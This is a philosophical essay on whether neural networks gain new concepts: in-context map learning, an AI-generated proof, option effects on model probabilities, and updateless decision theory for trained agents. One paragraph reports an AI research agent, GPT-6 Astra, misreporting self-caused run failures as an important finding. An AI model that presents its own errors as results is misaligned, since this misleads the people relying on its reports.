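No single test suits every purpose. An elicitation test, with a stated prompt and number of attempts, better distinguishes gaining a new concept from using an old one more reliably. Unprompted use comes in degrees, so it's hard to say whether a model that improves from 23% to 90% has become aware of a method or has come to favour it. But the tenant would pass an elicitation test before she thought of the sale, and Steele and Stefánsson still count that thought as awareness growth. Anyone who applies their standard to networks must therefore accept that a model can become aware of a method that a good prompt would already have elicited.

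## Whether a network can gain a new concept without changing its weights

Developers usually fix a language model's weights before release. Yet a user can write in a prompt that a "dax" is anything small or red, and the model can then classify a large red circle as a dax. Researchers call this in-context learning. The definition doesn't change the weights, but it affects the activations for the rest of the conversation.

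Fixed weights give a single function f of the context c and a question x. For each context, they also give a function of the question alone:

f_c(x) = f(c, x)

Suppose a small network has a third input, c, and computes OR of the other two inputs when c is 0 and XOR when c is 1. Changing c changes the output for inputs 1 and 1 without changing any weights. Few people would call this a new possibility, because both functions were already in the weights and c only switches between them. A prompt may be just a more elaborate switch, or it may supply something the weights lack.

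The word "dax" is a poor test because it only names a combination of "small" and "red". The model whose training text stopped in 1850 is a better one. Suppose a prompt describes a living thing, too small to see, that gets into wells and causes cholera. Every word is familiar, but the model may not have had this proposition before, and joining its old propositions with "not", "and" and "or" may not produce it. Explaining the bacillus to John Snow in familiar words would have made him aware of it, so the familiar wording is no reason to deny that the prompt makes the model aware of it.

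### Familiar words on an unfamiliar map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), studied what a prompt changes inside a model. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program moved around the grid, stepping each time to a word above, below or beside the current one, and recorded the words it visited. The model received only this sequence and had to continue it. Most of the tests used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

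For each word, the researchers averaged the activations from its recent appearances. They plotted these averages along the two directions of greatest variation. As the walk grew longer, the plot for a late layer came to resemble the grid, although the model was never given the grid itself. Earlier layers partly kept the words' ordinary meanings. When the words formed a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26.

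The model can't have stored each possible map in advance. Sixteen words can be arranged on the grid in 16! ways. Counting rotations and reflections as the same map leaves about 2.6 trillion maps, over 300 times the number of weights. Even a model already set up for a grid of these 16 words would need about 41 bits from the prompt to identify the right map, compared with one bit to switch between OR and XOR.

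To measure how well the activations match the map, Park, Lee and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy. If hᵢ is the average activation for word i,

E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all neighbouring words i and j

Suppose three words lie on a line in the order apple, car, bird, and each has a single activation. If the activations are 0, 3 and 1, the energy is 9 + 4 = 13. If they become 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 1 + 1 = 2, because neighbouring words now have closer activations. The researchers also measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gave to valid next words. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, so they concluded that the model learns the map first and then uses it to predict.

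The model's accuracy did not rise as the researchers' simplest estimate predicts for a model that only copies earlier steps of the walk. That estimate assumes copying succeeds once a word has appeared in the context. With 25 words, the chance that a given word has appeared within 50 draws is 1 − (24/25)⁵⁰, or about 0.87. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster, and the change of pace came later on larger grids.

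Old meanings can also survive alongside new ones. The researchers arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual weekly circle still dominated the activations, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two directions. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order well. This resembles awareness growth in one respect, because the model gained a new way to relate the days and kept the old one.

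### A simpler explanation of the map

Later researchers, including jackransome in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, have confirmed that the map appears, but they disagree about what it does. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model predicts the next word without using the map. Instead, it uses two kinds of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Previous-token heads carry information about each word to the word after it, and induction heads use this to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" once came after "apple", they predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Since every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, this rule always gives a valid answer.

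Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 heads by how strongly they behaved in each of these ways, then switched off the top 32 of each kind.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy after a long walk | Map in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Switching off 32 other heads at random left accuracy at about 0.85. The second row is the most informative because the network kept the map but lost most of its ability to use it.

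Arditi then showed how the map could arise as a by-product. Previous-token heads mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. To imitate this, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random list of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' lists:

new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i

One round of mixing was enough to make the grid appear in the plot. In the line of three words, "apple" becomes a blend of apple and car, while "car" becomes a blend of car, apple and bird. Neighbours end up close together because their blends have words in common.

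Arditi acknowledges that this explanation has gaps. Previous-token heads are active from the start, yet the map becomes clear only after a long walk. Real heads also pass on a transformed and reduced version of a word's activations, not a full copy. Park, Lee and colleagues had some preliminary evidence that the model uses the map, since changing the activations along the map's main directions affected the model's predictions. But the experiment no longer shows that the model learned a map and then used it.

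### What would distinguish a new concept from a familiar pattern

On the opposing reading, a prompt never gives a model a new concept. Training has taught the model a stock of patterns with open slots, such as lists, grids and definitions, and the model only infers which pattern the prompt follows and which words fill the slots. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism in a small Gemma 2 model that would fit this reading. Lower layers represent each example in the prompt using the earlier ones, and the model then combines these representations to infer the task. One could test the two readings by linking the words in an irregular way, unlike any pattern in the training text, and setting a task that copying cannot solve, such as naming the word two links along a given route. A model that has gained the concept should succeed on both a grid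 and the irregular map, while one that only fills in familiar patterns should succeed on the grid but fail on the irregular map, however long the walk.

One could defend the opposing reading by attributing to the model a pattern general enough to fit any set of links, but this would only mean that the model could learn any such map, which restates the fixed-space view.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* ran part of this test, using lines and grids but no irregular maps. Its four open models, from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, formed the maps much as Llama had. After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule such as "name the word two places below", and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The walk never jumps two places, so copying from it doesn't help. The best accuracy on this rule was around 40%, on the smallest grid.

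The models could follow the rule itself, since some exceeded 75% on the same grid when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. The map also faded when the words reappeared in the examples, so the models were not carrying it over to the new task. In a separate test, the models often failed even to name a valid next word when the walk was in the user's message and the answer had to be in the model's reply, although only a few formatting tokens separated the two and the map was just as clear.

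Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could write out their reasoning before answering. They did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates. Removing the written reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but sometimes raised those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If new awareness means gaining concepts a model can use, then the walks gave these models little of it. Stating a definition is a better candidate, since the models could use stated coordinates with a rule they had just been given. But this doesn't fully test whether a model can gain a new concept, because coordinates are among the most familiar patterns in text.

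### When nobody supplies the concept

In all these experiments, the researcher knew the map and put it in the prompt. But a model that reasons at length adds to its own context, so it can define something in one passage and rely on it many pages later, although nobody gave it the definition. Mathematical research is a good place to look for such cases, because people can compare the result with what mathematicians already knew.

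On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one leaves only one acceptable value for the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from those where almost none can. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

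Proofs in this field often encode each value in an error-correcting code, then test the encoding by reading a few symbols. The long code, a standard choice, lists the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value. With three possible values, there are 2³ = 8 such questions, so the encoding has eight symbols. A noise test checks whether symbols at slightly different positions usually agree.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is constructed recursively and is different from both the long code and the short code. The same release included a matrix multiplication method that Aaronson describes as completely different from the approach behind earlier records.

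Moshkovitz's judgement is strong evidence that the code was new to specialists. But she formed it on the first night, when apparently no human had yet understood the proof, and she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. The code may have seemed strange partly because of how the paper was written. After OpenAI refuted another well-known conjecture later that month, two researchers soon posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A simpler version of the new code might have more familiar parts.

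Inventing a code is also an accepted method in this field. Dor Minzer and two graduate students at MIT had posted a proof of a weaker conjecture on 14 September, and *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that they too used a new code. If a new code counts as a new idea when people devise it, it should also count when a model does. Gasarch (2026) mocks the double standard in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, where he says that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, unlike most mathematicians, and then admits that he is joking.

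Models have done less well at everyday research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

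One mistake from that round looks much like unawareness. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. If someone had asked whether the limit had caused them, Astra would presumably have understood at once. But its conclusion did not account for that possibility, just as the tenant's plans did not account for the sale of the flat.

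These findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of evidence. A conjecture is precisely stated, and a computer can check a formal proof of it. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. The new code also stood out among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released together, whereas Epoch graded whatever a model produced on each assigned task. The proof is evidence that a model can sometimes produce a new construction, though Epoch's results suggest that models often don't in ordinary work.

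### How the three views read the new code

On the fixed-space view, the model found the code but gained no new possibility. Its weights already allowed it to write the proof, just as a mathematician's brain allows her to write hers. The view therefore doesn't distinguish a proof that introduces a new code from one that uses the long code.

On the concept-forming view, the answer depends on what happened during the run. If the model could not use the code at the start, then defined it and relied on it in later steps, its awareness grew. A finished proof cannot establish this, because the model may have come close to the idea in training. One could test this by giving fresh copies of the model many attempts at a smaller problem that the code solves, with the definition in the prompt for only some copies. If only those copies succeeded, this would be good evidence that the definition supplied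 something new.

A sceptic can say that the model entertained no possibilities and that awareness grew only when mathematicians read the proof. Oddly, this implies that if nobody had understood the proof on the night of the release, nobody was aware of the new code, even though the proof was correct and relied on the code for page after page. A sceptic can accept this, since a calculator can print a number nobody has ever thought of. But a calculator doesn't define the number and then use the definition to reach further results, so the comparison is weaker for a long proof than for a single output.

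### Which system is the learner

These verdicts also depend on what counts as the learner, as Moshkovitz's exchange with a second model, Astra, shows. She asked it what the noise test in the proof guarantees, and it assembled a reasonable answer from claims scattered through the paper. The table shows which learners could use the new code at each stage if one copy of Astra ran as an agent that saved notes to a file and OpenAI later trained a successor on the paper. It assumes that Astra's weights predate the paper and that Astra could not have described the code without it.

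| Learner | With the paper in the prompt | In a new conversation | After OpenAI trains the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's weights | No | No | No |
| Astra's weights plus the current context | Yes | No | No |
| The agent with its notes | Yes | Yes, if it consults them | Yes, if it consults them |
| OpenAI's training process | No | No | Yes |

For the weights alone, the answer stays "no", because they don't change. They needed only the paper to use the code, but this shows a capacity to acquire a concept, which John Snow also had, rather than an existing capacity to use the code.

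If the learner is the weights plus the context, its awareness grows when the paper enters the prompt and shrinks when the conversation ends. Specifying whether the learner includes the context also clears up a difficulty with the elicitation test, in which the prompt may contribute to success. When the prompt contains a definition, success reveals little about a learner that excludes the context, because the definition is outside help. If the learner includes the context, the same prompt is a lesson, and success shows that the lesson worked.

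Text in the context counts toward a model's awareness only if the model can use it, so pasting in an encyclopedia would not automatically make the model aware of everything in it. The experiments with grids show that a model can hold a clear map in its activations and still fail to apply it. Similarly, a file of notes adds nothing to an agent's awareness if the agent never opens it. The agent must look up the code without a reminder when a problem requires it.

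The training process is the hardest learner to define. It includes the learning rule and the data, and perhaps also the engineers who choose them. If it does include the engineers, the process may become aware of the code as soon as one of them understands the paper, before any network has trained on it. That would be growth in a person's awareness, so a claim about what networks can come to entertain should leave the engineers out.

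It is best to credit a new concept to the system whose abilities one is comparing before and after, together with whatever it can consult without outside help. For a model during one conversation, that means the weights plus the context. For an assistant that works over many days, it also includes the assistant's notes. For a network in training, it means the network as its weights change. By this standard, a deployed model with fixed weights can become aware of something new, although it may lose that awareness when the conversation ends.

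## Whether decision theory for growing awareness can be applied to a trained agent

If a deployed model can become aware of something new, decision theory offers answers about what it should then believe and do, but those answers assume a lot about the agent. For example, *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) describes an agent with a fixed list of actions and a list of consequences that grows as she discovers more and includes an entry for "none of the above". She plans ahead by estimating how she will value consequences she can't yet describe. When her awareness grows, she may change her plan, but she still thinks the old plan was right given what she was aware of when she made it.

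The only such lists a network has are the labels that engineers attach to its outputs, so the theory is easiest to test on those labels.

### Changing the possibilities and changing the credences

Roussos divides awareness growth into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, the agent's set of propositions changes, and the agent decides which new propositions are the same as old ones. In the second, belief extension, the agent assigns credences to the enlarged set. Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between old credences fixed, belongs to the second stage. Roussos argues that nobody can state such a rule properly without a theory of the first stage, and that Mahtani's counterexamples show this.

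Roussos's formal model records which propositions an agent distinguishes within an awareness state and which it treats as the same across two states. A version of reverse Bayesianism that uses this record can handle cases like Mahtani's. In the example of the coin whose tails side may show Stonehenge instead of a lion, the agent could carry over "tails" as the same proposition and place Stonehenge under it. It would then preserve the ratio between its probabilities for heads and tails. The model doesn't determine which propositions the agent should treat as the same, but Roussos recommends making these identifications conservatively, without disturbing earlier reasoning about how the agent's possibilities fit together.

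Engineers carry out the first stage for a network's outputs, because the unit they labelled "rainy" keeps that label when they add another unit. Nobody does this for the features inside the network. A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints, but Ge and colleagues found that the directions of most features rotated by almost 90 degrees early in training. Treating the earlier and later directions as the same feature is therefore partly the researcher's decision.

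### Adding a class to a softmax classifier

Suppose a forecasting network has three outputs. On a given day their totals, called logits, are 2 for rainy, 1 for cloudy and 0 for sunny. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. An engineer then adds an output for mist, whose logit that day is 1.

| Class | Logit | e to the logit | Probability before | Probability after |
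|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.534 |
| Cloudy | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.197 |
| Sunny | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| Misty | 1 | 2.72 | none | 0.197 |

As with the earlier forecaster, the old ratios hold exactly. Rain is 2.72 times as probable as cloud in both columns, because their ratio depends only on their own two logits:

P(rainy) / P(cloudy) = e^(logit of rainy − logit of cloudy)

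So the classifier satisfies reverse Bayesianism, but only because of how softmax works, and it would also satisfy the rule where the rule gives the wrong answer. For example, if the outputs were "heads" and "lion" with equal logits, adding "Stonehenge" would push the probability of heads below one half. Softmax reduces the probabilities of all the old labels in the same proportion to make room for a new one, without the step in which an agent works out where the new possibility belongs.

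The ratios also hold only until the engineer retrains the network. The misty output needs suitable weights, and if training adjusts only those weights, the other logits don't change, but training normally adjusts all the weights. Suppose the day turns out misty, and training takes one step that changes only the four output constants. For each wrong class, the slope of the loss equals the probability that class received, so the logits of more probable wrong classes drop further. With a step size of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple, the logit for rain drops by 0.534 to 1.466 and the logit for cloud drops by 0.197 to 0.803. Rain is now only 1.94 times as probable as cloud.

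Shared layers spread the change further. Suppose a middle unit with an activation of 1 feeds the rainy output with a weight of 2 and the cloudy output with a weight of 1, which gives the logits in the table. If training on misty days raises that activation to 1.5, the logits become 3 and 1.5, and rain becomes 4.48 times as probable as cloud, even though no weight leading into either output has changed. The same can happen on any day when that unit is active, including days that look nothing like the misty ones.

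This does not show that the network has reasoned badly, because each misty day is also evidence about the weather, and reverse Bayesianism covers only growth without new evidence. During retraining, the same adjustments form the new category, set its probability and fit the network to the data, so we can't tell from a changed ratio which of the three caused it. Steele and Stefánsson also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general norm.

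An agent can even violate reverse Bayesianism overall while applying it to each of its priors. Schipper (2025) describes an agent that is slightly unsure of its prior. It has several candidate priors, gives each a degree of confidence, and acts on the one it trusts most. When it becomes aware of something new, it revises each prior by reverse Bayesianism and also revises its confidence in each. If it now trusts a different prior most, it switches to that one, and an observer sees a sudden change in the ratios between its old probabilities.

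### What language models do when someone adds an option

A language model usually reads its options in the prompt, so adding one changes the input and can change every logit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that softmax is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, with the logits as utilities. Within one prompt, the odds between two options therefore depend only on their two logits. If the odds also stay the same when the list of options changes, the model satisfies what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, but this must be tested empirically.

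Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. If D is the change in the log of the odds between the original two, their index is

2 / (1 + e^|D|)

which is 1 when the odds don't move. An index of 0.5 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of three. Of the six kinds of consistency that Buchanan and Foster tested, the models did worst on this one and on valuing an option the same wherever it appeared in the list. The models' rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences was not.

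Removing an option can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gave models survey questions, such as how important family is in their lives. It illustrates a recurring pattern with a model that gives 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". If "not at all important", which had almost no probability, is removed, the figures might change to 75% and 15%, reducing the ratio from 12 to 5.

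The most careful measurements come from Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of generating text. In one task, Jev had to identify the topic of a bank customer's message. The researchers offered it the right answer and the closest rival, then added a third option. They repeated the calls to separate the third option's effect from Jev's random variation, and measured that effect only on questions where both original answers had a non-negligible probability.

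Every kind of added option changed the odds. Even a news topic unrelated to banking that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 options on the list, the typical factor was between 2.2 and 2.8. But when a single option was added that wasn't a paraphrase, Jev's first choice on the banking questions changed in only 5 to 6% of cases, compared with 1% between identical calls.

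Two smaller models help explain the pattern. One scored each option separately before normalising, like the classifier with the added output, and adding an option barely changed its odds. The other was given the whole list in its prompt, and adding one option typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three. But the model that scored options separately lost the most accuracy as the list grew. Similarly, Jev's scores were stable when the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but it picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

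*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) ran a similar test on an open model and found another sign that the options jointly affect the model's choice. In 22 to 38% of the model's errors on longer lists, the right answer would have won a pairwise comparison with each of the other options.

Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, which is relevant to Roussos's first stage because a paraphrase restates an old possibility. An agent that recognised this would keep the right answer's probability the same and divide the wrong answer's probability between the two wordings. If it instead treated the paraphrase as a new possibility and kept the ratios between the old probabilities fixed, it would lower the probability of both original answers.

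| Option | Before | If ratios stay fixed | If the agent recognises the paraphrase | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.656 | 0.488 | 0.656 | 0.640 |
| Wrong answer | 0.344 | 0.256 | 0.172 | 0.236 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | none | 0.256 | 0.172 | 0.124 |

Jev came close to protecting the right answer, so it mostly treated the paraphrase as belonging with the original. But it did not treat the two as equals, since it gave the paraphrase only about a third of their joint share. Jev seems to carry out something like awareness revision, though imperfectly, and its output doesn't show which identification it has made.

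None of these experiments is a clean test of awareness growth, because the models had probably learned about every option in training, and a new option on a list can be a hint about what the questioner has in mind. But an irrelevant news topic is hardly a hint about a bank customer's message. The results are better evidence on the narrower question of whether we can read a model's output probabilities as credences in the listed propositions. For Jev, we can read them that way only relative to a particular list.

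### A game of Chicken with an unforeseen opponent

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin of the Center on Long-Term Risk ask what an updateless agent should do when its awareness grows. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments to gain an advantage over rivals before thinking of everything relevant.

In one version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. One driver, the predictor, moves first and can perfectly predict the policy of the other, Alice. Alice gets −10 if they crash, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves. If she simply reacts to what she sees, she will swerve when the predictor dares, because −1 is better than −10, and so the predictor will always dare. An updateless Alice does better by deciding in advance to dare whatever the predictor does, because the predictor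 foresees this and swerves.

Now suppose some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever Alice's policy is.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p(C) |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Here p(C) is Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy. The two policies are equally good when −10p(C) = −1, so she should plan to swerve if p(C) is above 1/10 and to dare if it is lower.

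But suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She thinks always daring is worth 0 and no other policy is worth more, so she commits to it. Then the predictor dares. She did not expect this, and it occurs to her that the predictor may be crazy.

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new thought and dares as planned. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had if it had been aware of both types of predictor, then follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice thinks she should have given each type a probability of 1/2, daring had an expected value of −5, compared with −1 for swerving, so she swerves. If she thinks she should have given crazy predictors a probability of only 1/20, daring had an expected value of −0.5, so she dares.

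The second case shows that an open-minded agent is still updateless. Alice always dares, and a normal predictor would have swerved against her, so the one she faces is almost certainly crazy and she is about to crash. She dares anyway because, although she revises her prior to include the new possibility, she doesn't conditionalize on the evidence that made her aware of it. Vierø's agent, by contrast, can choose a new plan based on her current situation.

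Being open-minded can leave Alice worse off. If her revised prior for crazy predictors would be above 1/10, a normal predictor can foresee that daring will make her think of them and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues call such an agent exploitable. They show that, in general, an agent cannot both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. One compromise is to be open-minded except where that would allow exploitation, but in this game that means always daring. They prefer to accept the exploitation. This seems reasonable, since an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start, and had given them the same prior, would also have planned to swerve, and a normal predictor would have taken the same advantage of her.

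### Demski's case for revising the prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives a different reason for open-mindedness, which is that an agent that strictly follows updateless decision theory (UDT) may never learn. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. Now suppose Omega returns every week with the same offer, based on the same toss. The calculation never changes, so the agent pays every week forever, even though it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will never receive the $10,000.

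Strange possibilities in the prior make this worse. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of one half to a world run by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent may then refuse Omega's offer on Earth for the sake of the lizards' reward, however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior will contain many strange possibilities like this one.

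Demski describes a condition called Eventual Learning to show what learning would require. At time t, the agent acts on the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t), and f(t) keeps growing. If f(t) is half of t, an agent in week 100 acts on what it knew in week 50. Such an agent pays Omega for a while and then stops. Demski does not insist on this exact condition. The main claim is that an updateless agent should defer to its prior only as far as it trusts that prior, and that people are still finding out which prior deserves their trust.

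A reader commenting on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objects that ordinary updatelessness already allows learning. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. An updateless agent will plan to do the computation and open the right envelope. Demski agrees that this works when each hypothesis concerns only its own world, but not when some hypotheses concern other worlds. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that it should value rainbows, which would be worth 100, or puppies, which would be worth 90. It will be able to find out which before it acts.

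| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out, then make the right one | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, the rainbow hypothesis also assigns value to rainbows made in the world where puppies are what matters. Always making rainbows is then the best policy, and the agent gains nothing from what it could find out. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". In reply to the original argument, another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding one policy might be balanced by worlds punishing it. Demski conceded overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out.

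A deeper objection in the same comments is that no general test separates safe updates from unsafe ones. Someone could punish an agent for revising its view of the right prior, just as the normal predictor punishes Alice. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, also doubts that there is a fully satisfactory way to implement updatelessness. Critics also say that an agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched basic results on when they would.

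For networks, the difference between the two proposals matters more than these disputes. One of the original authors notes in the comments that their version revises the prior only when the agent becomes aware of a new possibility or reflects on how to set priors. Demski's arguments concern a broader learning problem, which arises even if the agent was aware of every possibility from the start. The original version therefore requires distinguishing awareness growth from ordinary learning, which is hard to do in a network.

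### What the proposal requires of a network

To follow the original version, an agent needs four things:

1. an awareness state that someone can identify
2. a moment at which the state grows
3. a prior over the enlarged state
4. an earlier standpoint from which to judge policies again.

A very small network playing Alice's part shows why the awareness state is a problem. Its one input, x, is 0 if the predictor swerves and 1 if the predictor dares. The network computes wx + b, and the higher this total, the more likely the network is to dare. Suppose it trains only on games in which the predictor swerved. The slope of the loss with respect to w is proportional to x, which is always 0, so w stays at its random starting value. Training raises b to, say, 3. If w started at 0.2, then when a predictor dares, the total is 3.2 and the network dares with a probability of 96%.

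The network's response combines a constant learned from other games with a leftover random number. It looks like closed-minded commitment from outside, but the network has not weighed the case and stuck to a plan. Macé and colleagues note that a closed-minded policy can be undefined, for example if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the planned action. A network's policy has no such gaps, because the network produces an output for every input. If a rule forbids a move, an engineer can delete that move and rescale the probabilities of the others, which is one way to find the closest permitted policy. An output for a case therefore doesn't show that the network has considered it. To identify the network's awareness state, one has to choose a test of access, as with any other concept.

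Training may have no single moment when an agent's awareness grows. In Park and colleagues' image generators, different tests placed the appearance of the same ability 2,000 steps apart. But the agent doesn't need to identify such a moment, because it could reconsider its policy at regular intervals. If neither its awareness nor its prior has changed, it will reach the same answer as before and lose only computing time.

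The prior is harder to specify. Macé and colleagues assume a theory of how to set priors, and mention treating possibilities equally, favouring simple hypotheses and preserving old ratios as candidates. Pettigrew found that the usual arguments constrain responses to awareness growth much less than responses to evidence. Any agent therefore faces this problem, but training a network adds to the difficulty. If 30% of the predictors in a network's training games are crazy, the network learns to recognise them and learns how common they are from the same examples. It ends up with something like a posterior, and the prior it should have had before those games is not stored anywhere. The prior defined by random weights can't replace it, because that prior is over functions rather than types of opponent.

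One can ask a language model for a prior directly, but its answer may depend on which options the question lists. Suppose a model gives crazy predictors a probability of exactly 0.10. Rajput and colleagues describe a shift in the odds by a factor of about 1.35 as typical when one option is added. Such a shift would move the probability to 0.13 or 0.076. Swerving is the better choice at 0.13, and daring is better at 0.076. If a model's probabilities shifted as much as Jev's, mentioning a third, irrelevant type of opponent could decide whether the cars crash.

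The earlier standpoint is easier to recover for a network than for a person, because engineers can reload a saved checkpoint exactly, while nobody can restore a person's past state of mind. But the old checkpoint may lack the new concept. Alice needs a standpoint that combines her old evidence with her new awareness, and there may be no checkpoint from training that had both.

One can create this standpoint for a model that learns from its context by describing normal and crazy predictors in a fresh copy's prompt, leaving out the fact that this predictor has dared, and asking which policy is best. The model then has the concept without the evidence. This works only if the weights don't already contain the evidence, so the "outset" has to be the start of the conversation, not the start of training. The description may also act as evidence, because a model may infer that nobody would mention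 crazy predictors unless they were fairly common.

That inference would make a language model easy to exploit. In the original game, a normal predictor has to dare, and risks a crash if it has misjudged Alice. An opponent of a language model might only have to write a sentence about crazy predictors. An open-minded model would need a way of setting priors that does not raise a possibility's probability above 1/10 simply because an opponent mentioned it.

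### Whether the theory fails or holds approximately

A network can break the theory's rules and still fall within its scope. Reverse Bayesianism and open-minded updatelessness are meant to guide agents, and an agent that ignores good guidance is irrational, but the guidance still applies to it. People also break such rules, for example by changing their relative preferences when someone adds an irrelevant option. The better argument that the theory does not apply to networks is that, during training, nothing in a network corresponds to what the rules govern. Gradient descent does not first enlarge a set of propositions and then assign credences to them, and it leaves no prior for the network to return to.

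The alternative is to apply the theory to behaviour, without claiming that the network contains a list of possibilities or a stored prior. A researcher fixes the options, the prompt and the method of reading off probabilities, then checks how closely the model's choices follow the rules. Buchanan and Foster's results give this approach some support. Their models nearly always preferred an investment with a higher return and a lower risk, and they ranked investments consistently across separate choices, but the odds of choosing one option over another changed when a third was added. Describing the models in terms of beliefs and preferences therefore gave their rankings accurately, but not the strength of their preferences.

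Such a description must be checked task by task. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes this point about the finding that learning from a prompt can amount to Bayesian inference. The mathematical result holds under specific assumptions about the training data and does not extend to arbitrary prompts. A description of behaviour should also predict something that a simpler account does not. The small network dares because of a leftover weight, yet it also fits the description "closed-minded" on the one occasion when a predictor dares.

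A better test could use the game of Chicken. One could tell fresh copies of a language model that 2%, 5%, 20% or 50% of predictors are crazy, and ask each copy for its move after the predictor has dared. A model that reacts to the move it is shown should swerve every time, while a closed-minded one should always dare. An open-minded updateless model should dare at 2% and 5% and swerve at 20% and 50%. One could then add irrelevant types of opponent to the description and measure how far the switching point moves from 1/10.

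If a model passed, we could fairly say that it follows the open-minded policy in games like this one, whatever goes on inside it. But passing would not show that the model can notice a gap in its own awareness or set a sensible prior unaided, because the prompt would have supplied both the new possibility and its prior. The theory can therefore approximately describe a model with fixed weights and a known context, with an error that can be measured. The first conclusion is closer to the truth for a network that is still being trained, because the same adjustments change both what the network can represent and how probable it makes each outcome.
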